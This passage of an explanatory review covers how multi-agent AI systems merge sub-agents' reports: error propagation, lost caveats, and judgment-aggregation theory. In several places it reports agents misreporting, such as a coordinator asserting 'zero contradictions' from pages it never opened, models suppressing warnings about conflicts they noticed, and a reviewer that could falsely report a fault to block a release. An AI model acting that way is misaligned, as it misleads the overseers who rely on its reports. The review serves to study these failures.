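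REPA was also useful for repairs. When the researchers disabled one agent, a version of the model that ran the reasoning backwards identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose behaviour had changed most. In another test, they used REPA to choose one agent to receive extra documents. On average, accuracy was 19 points higher than with no documents, and token use was 16% higher.

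The model can't represent an integrator that notices a contradiction between two reports and discards the wrong one. Its matrices contain no negative numbers, so one report's error can only add to another's. The scores measure changes in content, not the chance of a wrong answer. In the prediction tests, the scoring model was not fully blind, because it received information about the planted error along with an instruction to ignore it. All three task models came from one family.

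*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests how systems recover from faults. It planted five kinds of fault in a chain of arithmetic steps, where each step needs the result of the one before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the steps, with 30 runs for each kind of fault. When a tool failed, the model did the calculation itself and always reached the right final answer. When an instruction was ambiguous, it succeeded in 30% of runs. It never recovered from conflicting sub-agent outputs, from false information in its context or from acting too early. Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting outputs in 10% of runs.

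Retrying made no difference to those three faults, because the second attempt started from the same bad input. The faults also spread to every later step, so a longer chain meant more damage. When Chen and colleagues gave the model a correct value from an earlier step and permission to repair what it found, it recovered in 67% of the runs with hidden faults. With permission alone, it recovered in 8%.

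The experiment is a simulation in which one agent plays every role, and the chain almost guarantees that an uncorrected error spreads, as the researchers acknowledge. The comparison between 67% and 8% is still informative, because the only difference was whether the model had something reliable to check against. An integrator that has only the reports usually lacks a reliable check, as the model did in the 8% condition.

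### What central checking achieved in practice

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison of systems with and without a central checker. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks covering web research, financial analysis, planning, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, except that one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. The teams and the single agents had the same tools and comparable computing budgets.

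Two of the arrangements are directly relevant to merging. In the independent one, three agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their outputs end to end, without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised one, an orchestrator directed three sub-agents over up to five rounds and cross-checked their work before combining it.

The study's best-known figures are its error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Kim and colleagues estimated these factors from the tokens in the run records, to measure how much extra work coordination failures caused. The factors do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every time would have had only 1.9 times its error rate.

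For wrong answers, the paper defines a separate, task-level factor, the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, and puts it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. On average, independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks, centralised teams on 46.3% and single agents on 46.6%, which gives similar factors of 1.18 without central checking and 1.01 with it.

| | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
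|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-level factor | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Task-level factor, from average success rates | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Average number of turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 |

Banu cites 17.2 and 4.4 as support for the bound on amplification and describes them as ratios of error rates, but Kim and colleagues define them differently. Even if they were ratios of error rates, Banu's bound does not allow a ratio above 3 with three agents. In the task-level figures, checking helped, as the theorem predicts, but by far less than you would expect from 17.2 and 4.4. In a regression that controlled for the other coordination measures, the trace-level factor had no significant effect on performance by itself.

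So on average a central checker made up for the harm of splitting the work, but took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. Results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, where agents could examine filings, news and operations separately, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, the figures were 28.2% and 56.8%, so central checking did not make up for the harm of splitting the work.

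Logical contradictions fell by nearly half, from 16.8% in independent teams to 9.1% in centralised ones, but accumulated numerical errors fell only from 23.2% to 18.3%. An orchestrator comparing several outputs can see that two statements conflict, but a slightly wrong figure looks like any other. Overall, the arrangements with some checking had 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents. That is far below the 60% in the worked example, although it is a net figure that also includes any new errors the teams made.

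Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on the web research benchmark. Under central control, weak orchestrators with strong sub-agents did slightly better than strong orchestrators with weak sub-agents in all three model families. The Claude teams, for example, scored 42% with the weak orchestrator and 37% with the strong one. These differences are small and come from a handful of configurations, but they don't support the idea that a company can use cheap sub-agents and rely on an expensive integrator to fix their work. Orchestrators stronger than the newest models in the main comparison (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) may catch more errors.

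### How many errors integrators catch

Anthropic tested a task close to an integrator's. A listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on reports from four scripted scouts, each covering part of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about matters that affect the decision, and nobody tells the listener that a source may be unreliable. The scouts' areas partly overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest report.

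Anthropic compared the listeners with two fixed strategies. One averages every scout's report, and the other excludes the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Some current models can therefore work out, without a warning, which source to distrust.

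They could do so because the scouts' reports overlapped and the listener could learn over many decisions. The payment review has neither advantage, since each module has one reviewer and the integrator reads each report once. A false statement about refunds won't conflict with another module's report unless that report happens to cover the same behaviour. The company could create overlap by assigning two reviewers to some modules.

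*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder situation, in which an agent has only one report on each subject. The researchers asked 14 models to summarise three documents, with a sub-agent to read each one. The sub-agent returned only five sentences, in which the researchers had replaced one main claim with a false one. In the report on the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, the false claim was that the Transformer uses convolution instead of attention.

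On average, the models repeated the false claim in their own summaries 40.1% of the time, ranging from 22.5% for the best model to 61.4% for the worst. The rate was higher for papers that appeared after the models' training, which the models could not check against what they had learned. Even on items a model had answered correctly without the sub-agent, it accepted the false report 26.8% of the time.

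The same test gave much worse results on questions about long documents. The models adopted the false claim in 94.7% of all cases, and in 91.9% of the cases where they had been right without help. Handling long material is a main reason for using sub-agents, so these results are probably more relevant to many systems than the earlier ones.

An adoption rate of 40.1% means that the models caught at most 59.9% of the false claims. The true share may be lower, because a summary can omit a claim that the model never doubted. The 60% in the payment example is therefore about the best that the average model in this test could have achieved on short reports. On long documents, the catch rate is at most about 5%. At that rate, the chance of an error on the manager's page is 32%, barely below the 33% for pasting the reports together. An integrator that also adds an error of its own more than 2% of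 the time makes an error on the page more likely than pasting would.

These errors were planted and written to be plausible, so a sub-agent's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Most of the 14 models were also small or mid-sized. Yang and colleagues tested four stronger ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, but only with false web search results. Those models adopted the false answer about half the time, and on 33% to 40% of the questions they could answer correctly by themselves. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for the newest models reading sub-agents' reports.

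Models sometimes notice a problem and pass the error on anyway. In a test where a calculator returned wrong results, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in about nine out of ten of the runs where they went on to give the wrong number. In most of those runs, they had also written down the correct value. Across the search and calculator tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a planted error included a warning to the user, and most of the warnings came from one model. Yang and colleagues did not measure warnings in the sub-agent test. If integrators behave the same way, their doubts will appear in their working notes but rarely reach the manager.

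Instructions help a little. On six of the models, a prompt to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption of the sub-agents' false claims from 39.0% to 35.2%, without reducing accuracy when the reports were correct. If every claim not adopted counts as caught, the payment company's risk would fall from about 14.5% to 13.2%. A prompt to compare each report with the model's background knowledge lowered adoption further, to 29.3%, which would bring the risk to 11.1%. But it also reduced accuracy on correct reports from 68.1% to 63.7%, and these errors introduced by the integrator count against any gain from adopting fewer false claims.

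## What is lost when many reports become one

An integrator can mislead the manager without writing anything false. If it leaves out the double refund, the company releases a system that pays some customers twice. Synthesis loss occurs when an integrator combines reports and something in one of them disappears without anyone deciding to reject it.

In synthesis loss, the integrator leaves out a finding without judging whether it matters. For example, it writes a page about test coverage and performance, and a finding about a double refund doesn't appear because it fits neither topic. In an override, the integrator does make that judgement. It reads about the double refund, decides that it is too rare to matter, and recommends release. An error puts something false into the result, such as a claim that refunds go to the wrong card.

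A finding can be missing from the merged report because the integrator rejected it without saying so (a silent override) or because it was lost without any decision being made. People can dispute a rejection if they know about it, but a lost finding involves no judgement to dispute. The merged report looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the integrator's working notes or a record of its merge decisions. Studies that compare only the source reports with the merged report may therefore count some silent overrides as losses.

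### Why nobody notices the gap

Most checks start from the finished text, as the citation agent in Anthropic's research system does, so they can't catch a claim that was left out. Catching omissions requires checking whether each finding in the twenty reports appears in the finished text. A completeness check can automate part of this, but the manager has to do the rest by reading the reports, which the integrator was supposed to make unnecessary.

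Grades for the finished work often don't show the gap either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* draws on more than 2,500 recorded runs in 488 scenarios and sorts 20 kinds of failure into four groups: finding and briefing other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct. The agents in these runs act for different people or organisations rather than under one orchestrator, but several of the failures involve the same kind of handover.

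In one legal task, the lead agent was writing a zoning report and stated that nobody had supplied the text of the ordinance. The only other agent in the system had the text, but the lead never asked for it. The report still scored 0.91 out of 1. In a sales task, the coordinating agent obtained a legal approval with two conditions, a 12-month limit on price protection and a 7% renewal cap, but never passed it to the agent that kept the customer records. That run scored only 0.55, because the grader had a list of the entries the database should contain. Without such a list, a grader has no reason to mark down a document that looks complete.

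### Following a marked item through a team

*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of information directly. Its 900 tasks involve building software, running it and managing data, and each is for a team of two to six agents. Each task tests for a particular failure, such as breaking a rule under pressure from other agents, spreading a false belief, or leaking private information from an earlier task.

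In 232 of the tasks, the researchers followed a marker through the team. They gave the first agent a unique string, such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5, which the others should pass on unchanged. A program then searched every agent's output for exactly that string. Agents that receive nothing from others form layer 0, and every other agent sits one layer below its deepest predecessor. The score is

retention = deepest layer where the marker appears / deepest layer in the team

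If the team ends at layer 3 and the marker last appears at layer 2, retention is 67%.

The researchers tested four small or older models. Over all arrangements, average retention was 94.0% for Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, 80.3% for GPT 4.1 mini and 62.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite between Qwen and GPT. The arrangement of the team made a large difference:

| | Retention in a chain | Retention where branches meet | Retention when all agents are connected | Marker dropped per handover, chain | Marker dropped per handover, branches that meet |
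|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 97% | 82% | 100% | 3% | 16% |
| Gemini | 84% | 64% | 100% | 8% | 27% |
| GPT | 76% | 49% | 100% | 16% | 33% |
| Llama | 48% | 21% | 100% | 40% | 65% |

Topology, meaning who passes messages to whom, explained from 7% of the variance in retention (for Qwen) to 40% (for Llama). These figures don't isolate the effect of merging, because they cover five arrangements, including one where every agent is connected to every other and the marker hardly needs forwarding. For GPT 4.1 mini, the difference between a chain and branches that meet narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.058).

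The drop rate per handover is better evidence. It measures how often the next agent's output omitted the marker, counting only cases where the previous agent's output contained it. In all four models, the rate was higher where branches meet, by a factor of 1.6 to 5.

Mazumder and colleagues also read the records of the 90 runs in which branches met and the marker failed to reach the end. In 47 of them, at least one incoming report contained the marker but the merged text did not. They call this synthesis loss. In another 22, no incoming report contained the marker, nearly always because the first agent had never written it into a message. In the remaining 21, the merged text contained the marker, but a later agent dropped it.

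One of the 47 cases involved a data-retention rule. Three agents reported to a fourth, which had to write a plan for a data system. One report carried the marker DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS, which stood for requirements to keep the raw data for 97 days and to replace personal details with coded values. The fourth agent, running on GPT 4.1 mini, wrote a plan that covered how data would enter the system, where it would run and how heavily it should load the processors. The plan mentioned neither requirement, so an engineer could build the whole system from it and not learn about the 97-day rule until an audit.

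A merge can drop a rule even when a report labels it as important. In another case, one of two reports included a restriction on where software images may come from and marked it a "Critical Security Constraint", but the restriction was missing from the merged configuration.

The researchers attribute the pattern to competition between inputs. An agent in a chain works from a single input. An agent that merges three reports must build one plan from them, and a rule that only one report mentions can look like a detail of that branch. This explanation fits the cases they describe, but the study supports it less convincingly than it shows where the loss happens. The experiment didn't vary how many branches carried the rule, and the average number of incoming branches had almost no correlation with retention (r = −0.07).

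Searching for an exact string is also a strict test, because a rule can survive in other words after its label is gone. But none of the 47 merged texts contained even one word of the marker, and in the two published cases the rule itself was gone too. Some of the 47 omissions may still have been choices by the merging agent. In the paper's opening example, one agent required a verified software image and another named a different image, so the merging agent had to pick one.

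Today's strongest models would probably do better, since the strongest of these four lost the least. But low loss rates add up, just as low error rates do. If each of the twenty reviews contains one important finding and the integrator has a 2% chance of losing each one, at least one will go missing in a third of runs.

### Summaries of summaries

Much of the loss can happen before the merge, when an agent turns its work into a report. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. Each round starts from a different situation, so only the rules carry over. A reference model that received a summary of the rules from the game's designer, in at most 300 characters, reached the goal in 95.8% of rounds, against 0.6% without it.

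Each experiment ran for eight rounds. In the basic version, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Liu then changed one thing at a time. The scores below are for gpt-6.1-sol, averaged over the last four rounds of the ten games where it lost the most:

| Who plays | What the player receives | What the writer of the note could read | Score |
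|---|---|---|---|
| A new agent each round | A note | The previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A new agent each round | A note | The previous note and all rounds so far | 3.47 |
| A new agent each round | The full record | (no note) | 4.29 |
| One agent throughout | Its own history | (no note) | 4.24 |

The total loss is 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 marks. Replacing the agent lost no marks, because a newcomer with the full record did as well as the agent that had played every round. Summarising once lost 4.29 − 3.47 = 0.82 marks. Writing each note from the previous one lost a further 3.47 − 1.65 = 1.82 marks, or 70% of the total.

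Writing from the full record recovered only part of the loss. GPT-6 Astra regained 82% on its ten worst games, but the weaker gpt-5.6-terra regained only 40%. Over all 56 games, gpt-6.1-sol regained 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost.

Better instructions made little difference. Liu asked gpt-6.1-sol to revise the inherited note, to mark what it had verified, or to keep a list of what was confirmed and what was still open, but none of these instructions had nearly as much effect as access to the record. A longer note did help. The basic version scored 3.83 at 1,500 characters, but doubling the length again brought no further gain.

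The notes suggest why. When one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time, but when a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. Agents passed on conclusions well, but a rule that takes several rounds to discover begins as observations that mean little by themselves. An agent that doesn't yet know an observation matters leaves it out, so the next agent can't combine it with what happens later.

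Liu studied chains rather than merges. An integrator has an advantage over a player in a chain because it reads many reports side by side, but it can still connect only what the reports contain. Suppose the refund module and the ledger each record amounts in either cents or whole euros, and refunds go wrong if the units differ. Each sub-agent knows only its own module's unit, so each can honestly put the chance of a fault at 50%. The integrator can't determine from these two estimates whether there is a fault, but it could if the sub-agents had reported "cents" and "euros". *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that never gets into a message and evidence that arrives but the reader fails to use, and finds that reports of probabilities have built-in limits.

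A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, puts a ceiling on any repair. Let Θ be the fact in question, such as whether refunds can go wrong, and let I(Θ; x) measure how much x reduces the uncertainty about it. With w for the sub-agents' full records, r for their reports and y for the merged page, as before,

I(Θ; y) ≤ I(Θ; r1, ..., rn) ≤ I(Θ; w1, ..., wn)

The left-hand inequality assumes that the integrator has no evidence of its own. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) applies this result to teams of agents. However many reports a system derives from the same evidence, together they can't contain more information than that evidence. If none of the twenty reports includes a test result, asking five more agents to rewrite them therefore can't recover it, and someone has to return to the records.

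This matters most in hierarchies, where a team leader summarises five reports and a supervisor summarises the leaders' summaries. Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the agents' working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. In the payment review, that would mean reading a million tokens instead of 30,000. As a compromise, the top integrator could read the original twenty reports instead of the leaders' summaries, which would take fewer tokens than the raw record and avoid one round of summarising.

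### Loss on the way down

Instructions also lose content. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had seven models build AI agents for business tasks such as checking contracts or summarising customer calls. In their own set-up, an orchestrator interviews a simulated customer, then delegates the programming to a sub-agent that sees only what the orchestrator writes to it.

In several tasks, the finished agent receives documents in a field called "file_data", and the orchestrator has this name. In one contract-checking build, an orchestrator running on Opus 4.8 told its sub-agent only that "The document text is whatever is in the input". The sub-agent guessed at the field name and wrote code that looked for "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished agent never read the contracts it was supposed to check. It scored 0.37, while a similar build whose instructions mentioned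 decoding the "file data" scored 0.50.

Srivastava and colleagues found this kind of loss in 29 of 292 builds, about 10%. That is a minimum, because they searched only for exact field names, and most of what an orchestrator fails to pass on would not show up in such a search. Of the 29 cases, 24 came from the contract-checking task, whose specification had no separate section on the input format. Within that task, the affected builds averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44.

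Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4 of the 18 builds that needed it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both read the documents when they worked in their makers' own coding tools, where the same agent reads the specification and writes the code. Stronger models reduce this loss, and so does passing on the specification as a file instead of describing it, which the researchers plan to do.

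Limits and permissions can disappear the same way. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* lists delegated tasks that dropped or altered a price ceiling, a cap on renewals or a required approval. In the payment review, the refund sub-agent may never learn that the company wanted a test of dropped connections. Comparing its report with the page would then not reveal the omission, because it happened before the report was written.

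### Uncertainty absorption

James March and Herbert Simon's *Organizations* (1958) describes a similar problem in human organisations, which it calls "uncertainty absorption". People draw conclusions from evidence and then pass on the conclusions without the evidence. Whoever receives the conclusions has little to check them against, and may not learn of doubts that the first person had.

"No problems found in the refund module" may rest on three hundred tests or on three, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone. Agents also tend to accept such sentences. In one run from the taxonomy, a coordinating agent relied on web pages that two other agents had quoted and wrote "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". It happened to be right, but it had not opened any of the pages. The researchers did not see an agent go back to a source to test another agent's factual claim in any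 of the recorded runs.

Uncertainty absorption describes the merge itself less well. It drops the evidence and keeps the conclusion, but in the data-retention case the conclusion was lost too. It also doesn't cover the observations in Liu's games that never became conclusions because no single player could interpret them.

An employee whose warning was left out of the final document may read it and complain, but a sub-agent has usually finished its work before the document exists and never sees it. But a system can store everything a sub-agent saw and did, while much of what an employee learns stays in that person's head. In Liu's games, a new agent that read this record played as well as one that had been there from the start. Evidence that a report leaves out is therefore recoverable as long as the developer keeps it.

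### What the merging step learns to keep

Training may do little to reward integrators for preserving caveats. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score, called a reward, for its attempt at a task and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. According to Zhang, developers can reward the merging step for the team's final result or give it a separate reward, for instance for including the fact needed for the next decision.

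The best-documented case in his survey is Kimi K2.5, an earlier version of the system with 300 sub-agents. Its orchestrator's reward was

r = r_perf + λ1 r_parallel + λ2 r_finish

The first term scores the final result, the second rewards real speed gains from parallel work, and the third rewards making sure every sub-agent finishes, but none scores the merge itself. Moonshot reduced the weights on the second and third terms (λ1 and λ2) to zero during training, so by the end only the final result counted.

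Suppose the payment integrator trains on past reviews and gets a reward of 1 for the right decision on release and 0 for the wrong one. In one review, a double refund is possible but so rare that release was the right decision. A page that recommends release gets 1 whether or not it mentions the double refund, so training doesn't favor including the warning, even though the manager would want to know what to watch for after release.

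A warning that changes the outcome receives some credit, but the signal is weak. In the simplest methods, every step of a run receives the same credit, R − R̄, where R is the run's reward and R̄ is the average for comparable runs. Zhang points out that one critical message can turn a run of 1,500 steps from failure into success and still receive no more credit than a routine one. Only one of the 84 works he collected estimates how much each message contributed.

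Rewarding the inclusion of the fact that the next decision needs would be better, but it favours facts that the agents use later in the run, while a caveat for the manager matters after the run ends. Zhang also describes training that discourages copying sub-agents' summaries word for word, because copying can look like progress without adding anything. That makes sense for most text, but a rule like "97 days" has to be copied exactly.

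It is unknown how much this explains the losses in current products. Zhang found no public information on whether OpenAI or Anthropic train their coding agents to coordinate. Reinforcement learning need not cause these losses, since a grader with a list of the caveats the merged report should include could reward an integrator for keeping them.

### Omissions that do no harm

An integrator that kept everything would give the manager 30,000 tokens to read, and the integrator would then serve no purpose. A summary is meant to leave things out, so the number of missing items can't measure how bad it is.

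One harmless kind of omission is repetition. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* gives an exact condition for when a further report Z adds nothing to the reports R that a reader already has:

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

This condition means that a reader who knows R learns nothing more about the question Θ from Z. If R is what is already on the page, the integrator can safely leave out any Z that meets the condition. It can reduce nineteen reports without problems to one sentence naming the modules, but it can't leave out the double refund, because nothing else on the page implies it.

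Many details are new to the reader but still don't belong in the merged report, such as how long each test took. A detail should be included if omitting it could change what the reader does. Leaving it out does no harm if the manager would release the system either way, but it is harmful if knowing the detail would lead the manager to delay the release, limit it to a few customers or watch refunds more closely, even when the report's recommendation is correct. The number of reports that mention a detail is a poor guide to whether it matters, because a problem in one module will normally appear in only one report. The retention rule also came from only one.

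The integrator has to make this judgement without knowing everything the reader will use the page for. A manager who only has to say yes or no needs less than the engineer who will be on call that night, and both may get the same page. Omissions are much less dangerous if the system keeps the original reports and links the page to them. The engineer can then spend a few minutes looking up what happens after a lost connection, even if nobody foresaw the question.

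## Why a merged answer cannot keep every sub-agent's judgment

Even an integrator that loses nothing and adds no errors must decide what to write when two reports contradict each other. If one reviewer finds the refund module safe and another doesn't, the integrator can't take a position without overruling one of them. An integrator that tries to be fair by siding with the majority on every point can produce a page that contradicts itself, and no policy much like majority rule avoids this in every case.

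### Three reviewers and a contradiction

Suppose the company has three sub-agents, A, B and C, review the refund module. It will release the module if refunds are correct and the log records every refund, and will otherwise hold it back. The reviewers reach these judgments:

| | Refunds are correct | The log records every refund | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
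| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer applied the company's rule correctly. But an integrator that follows the majority in every column would write that the module meets both conditions for release and yet should not be released. To be consistent, it has to go against two of the three reviewers on at least one question. It can recommend release and overrule B and C, or recommend holding the module back and reject a condition that two reviewers said was met.

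This is the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars raised it in the 1980s about courts with several judges, where a verdict can depend on both whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. The dilemma gets worse with more conditions. If there are three conditions and each of three reviewers finds a different one unmet, every condition passes two to one, although all three reviewers reject release.

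### The impossibility theorem

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider any procedure that takes each member's yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions and returns one set of judgments for the group. The propositions include P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". In the example, P is "refunds are correct", Q is "the log records every refund", and "P and Q" means "release".

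The group's judgments must be complete, meaning that for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation. They must be consistent, so the group never accepts both. They must also be deductively closed, so the group accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted. List and Pettit assume that each member's judgments meet these standards.

They then place three conditions on the procedure. Universal domain requires it to work for every possible combination of such judgments, including combinations like the one in the table above. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who made which judgment, so if B and C swapped reports, the result would be the same. Systematicity requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

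No procedure satisfies all of these requirements. The table shows why for three reviewers. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a claim can depend only on how many reviewers support it. P, Q, and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it accepts P and Q while denying that both hold. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a claim it did not accept. The proof extends to larger odd groups by adding pairs of reviewers, one who accepts both conditions and one who rejects both. With an even number, the same construction leaves "P and Q" and its negation with equal support, so the group must again accept both or neither.

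The theorem covers yes-or-no judgments, not degrees of confidence, and it shows only that every procedure fails for some combinations of judgments. It doesn't apply directly when twenty reviewers each judge a different module, because there are no competing judgments. It becomes relevant when the company assigns several reviewers to one module to catch more errors. An integrator that writes a synthesis follows no fixed procedure, but with these three reports it still has to give something up, and the synthesis may not show what.

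### What each way out gives up

The integrator could count votes on the two conditions and derive the recommendation from the result. Both conditions pass, so the integrator recommends release. This gives up systematicity, because the reviewers' votes on release no longer count, but the reasons on the page support its conclusion.

There is also an argument from accuracy, which *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) traces to Condorcet's jury theorem. If reviewers judge each condition independently and better than chance, voting on the conditions is more likely to give the right conclusion than voting on the conclusion. For a payment system, though, blocking a sound module and releasing a faulty one are not equally serious mistakes. Suppose each of the three reviewers is right about each condition 80% of the time. Voting on the conditions then approves a sound module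 80% of the time, and voting on release approves it 70% of the time. But if refunds are correct and the log is incomplete, voting on the conditions wrongly releases the module 9% of the time, and voting on release does so 7% of the time.

Reviewers can also manipulate a vote on conditions, as Dietrich and List show with the same pattern of votes in a university committee. If C cares only about stopping the release, C can falsely report that the log is incomplete. That condition then fails two to one, and the module isn't released. The page now lists a fault that C doesn't believe in and omits the one that C found. An AI reviewer could learn to do this if its training rewarded stopping releases rather than accurate findings. A reviewer that cares only about getting the findings right has no reason to lie under this rule.

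A vote on release alone goes two to one against. This rule resists manipulation better, because no reviewer can get the decision it prefers by misstating its view on release. But it gives up completeness, since the group takes no position on refunds or the log and the engineers don't learn what to fix. An integrator writing a page of prose may well add a reason anyway, and whichever condition it names, two of the three reviewers said that condition was met.

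The integrator could also choose the consistent page that is closest to the reports as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes the usual method, which counts the judgments on which a candidate page differs from each report and adds up the counts:

| Candidate page | Differs from A | Differs from B | Differs from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
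| Both conditions met, release | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Refunds correct, log incomplete, hold | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Refunds wrong, log complete, hold | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither condition met, hold | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three pages tie, so whoever writes the tie-breaking rule decides whether customers get the new module. Some critics object that this method counts one disagreement twice, since A and B differ on release only because they differ on the log. They propose counting the fewest logically coherent changes that turn one set of judgments into the other. Under that measure, A is one change from B and one from C, while B and C are two apart, so release wins outright. The result therefore depends on which of two reasonable distance measures is used.

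Like voting on the conditions, this method gives up systematicity, and a reviewer can exploit it. Under the first measure, if B falsely adds that refunds are wrong, the third page wins with a total of 3. This stops the release, but the winning page lists the log as complete, which is the opposite of what B found.

Another option is to drop anonymity and let one reviewer's judgments stand for the group's. The result is then always consistent, and the other reviewers can't manipulate it. Dietrich and List prove that, for problems like this one, no other rule prevents manipulation while always giving complete and consistent results and allowing each proposition to be either accepted or rejected. But the result is then only as trustworthy as the chosen reviewer. List and Pettit describe a milder version in which an authority settles only the contradictory cases and members can appeal. An integrator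 that resolves conflicts by its own judgment resembles that authority, except that its sub-agents usually can't appeal.

The integrator can also give priority to questions instead of reviewers, settling them in a fixed order so that each answer limits the later ones. If it starts with the two conditions, it releases the module. If it starts with release, it must conclude that the log is incomplete when it takes refunds second, or that refunds are wrong when it takes the log second, so the order alone determines which fault the engineers look for.

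Finally, the page could leave disputed points open. With three propositions, a threshold of more than two thirds guarantees consistency, and in the example nothing reaches it. List and Pettit expected most groups that worked this way to be unable to get anything done. That is less of a problem when a manager can decide, but a manager who had to settle every dispute would do much of the integrator's work.

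### When the reviewers talk first

The dilemma disappears if the reviewers' views line up before anyone counts them, so the company could let A, B and C discuss the module. But agents can also reach agreement because those who disagree keep quiet. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model when a correct minority can still win over a group. It can do so only if the share of dissenting agents that state the majority's answer anyway is below

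c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here a is how often an agent that states the majority's answer also adopts it privately, and γ is the net rate at which agents that see dissent switch to the right answer. With γ at 0.6 and a at 0.5, the threshold is about 55%. In tests on nine models, telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the benefit of discussion.

Different models may gain more from talking to each other. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed their answers, and this worked better than simply combining the answers on four kinds of task, including forecasting and detecting hidden malicious behaviour. How much discussion helps depends partly on whether the agents share what they know or only their conclusions.

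### Pooling conclusions and pooling evidence

All the voting rules above pool only the reviewers' conclusions. Suppose B answered "no" on the log because one refund, made after a lost connection, never appeared in it, while A and C tested only ordinary refunds. The vote on the log is two to one in favour, but a single missing refund proves that the log is incomplete. An integrator that has B's test result can check it instead of counting votes.

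An integrator that works this way is pooling evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jon Williamson argued in 2009 that we should merge evidence and form judgments afterwards. The impossibility theorem doesn't restrict this method, because the integrator no longer derives its answer from the verdicts alone.

The merging agent needs the reviewers' evidence even when their verdicts agree. Suppose four reviewers know the same three facts in favour of release, and each also knows one fact against it that the others don't. All seven facts carry equal weight. Each reviewer sees three facts for release and one against, and so recommends release. Together, they have three facts for release and four against. No rule for combining the four verdicts can detect this, because the verdicts would be the same if the four facts against release did not exist.

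Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and experiments on it go back to Stasser and Titus in the 1980s. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes two habits that make human groups fail these tasks. People mention shared facts more often than private ones, and they tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a version for AI agents. Groups of four chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property. The facts shared by all four agents supported the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents should have outweighed them. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Across 400 runs per model, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of runs with Mythos 5, and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

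The facts were therefore sufficient, and the models could do the reasoning. Most of the groups did worse than a coin toss, as one would expect if their members mainly followed the shared facts. Anthropic compares this with human groups, where people either never mention facts that only they know or don't press them once a consensus has formed. Mythos 5's result suggests that stronger models will narrow the gap, although even its groups were wrong about one time in seven.

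That experiment had no integrator, but *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which a coordinator questioned the other agents one at a time and then made the decision. It used legal, financial, medical and software problems, and identified a minimal set of facts needed for a correct decision in each. Across eight models, success was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were spread over a team than when one model had them all. It fell another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in source documents. An integrator that can question the agents holding the evidence therefore still does worse than one that has the evidence itself.

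### Whether the evidence fits

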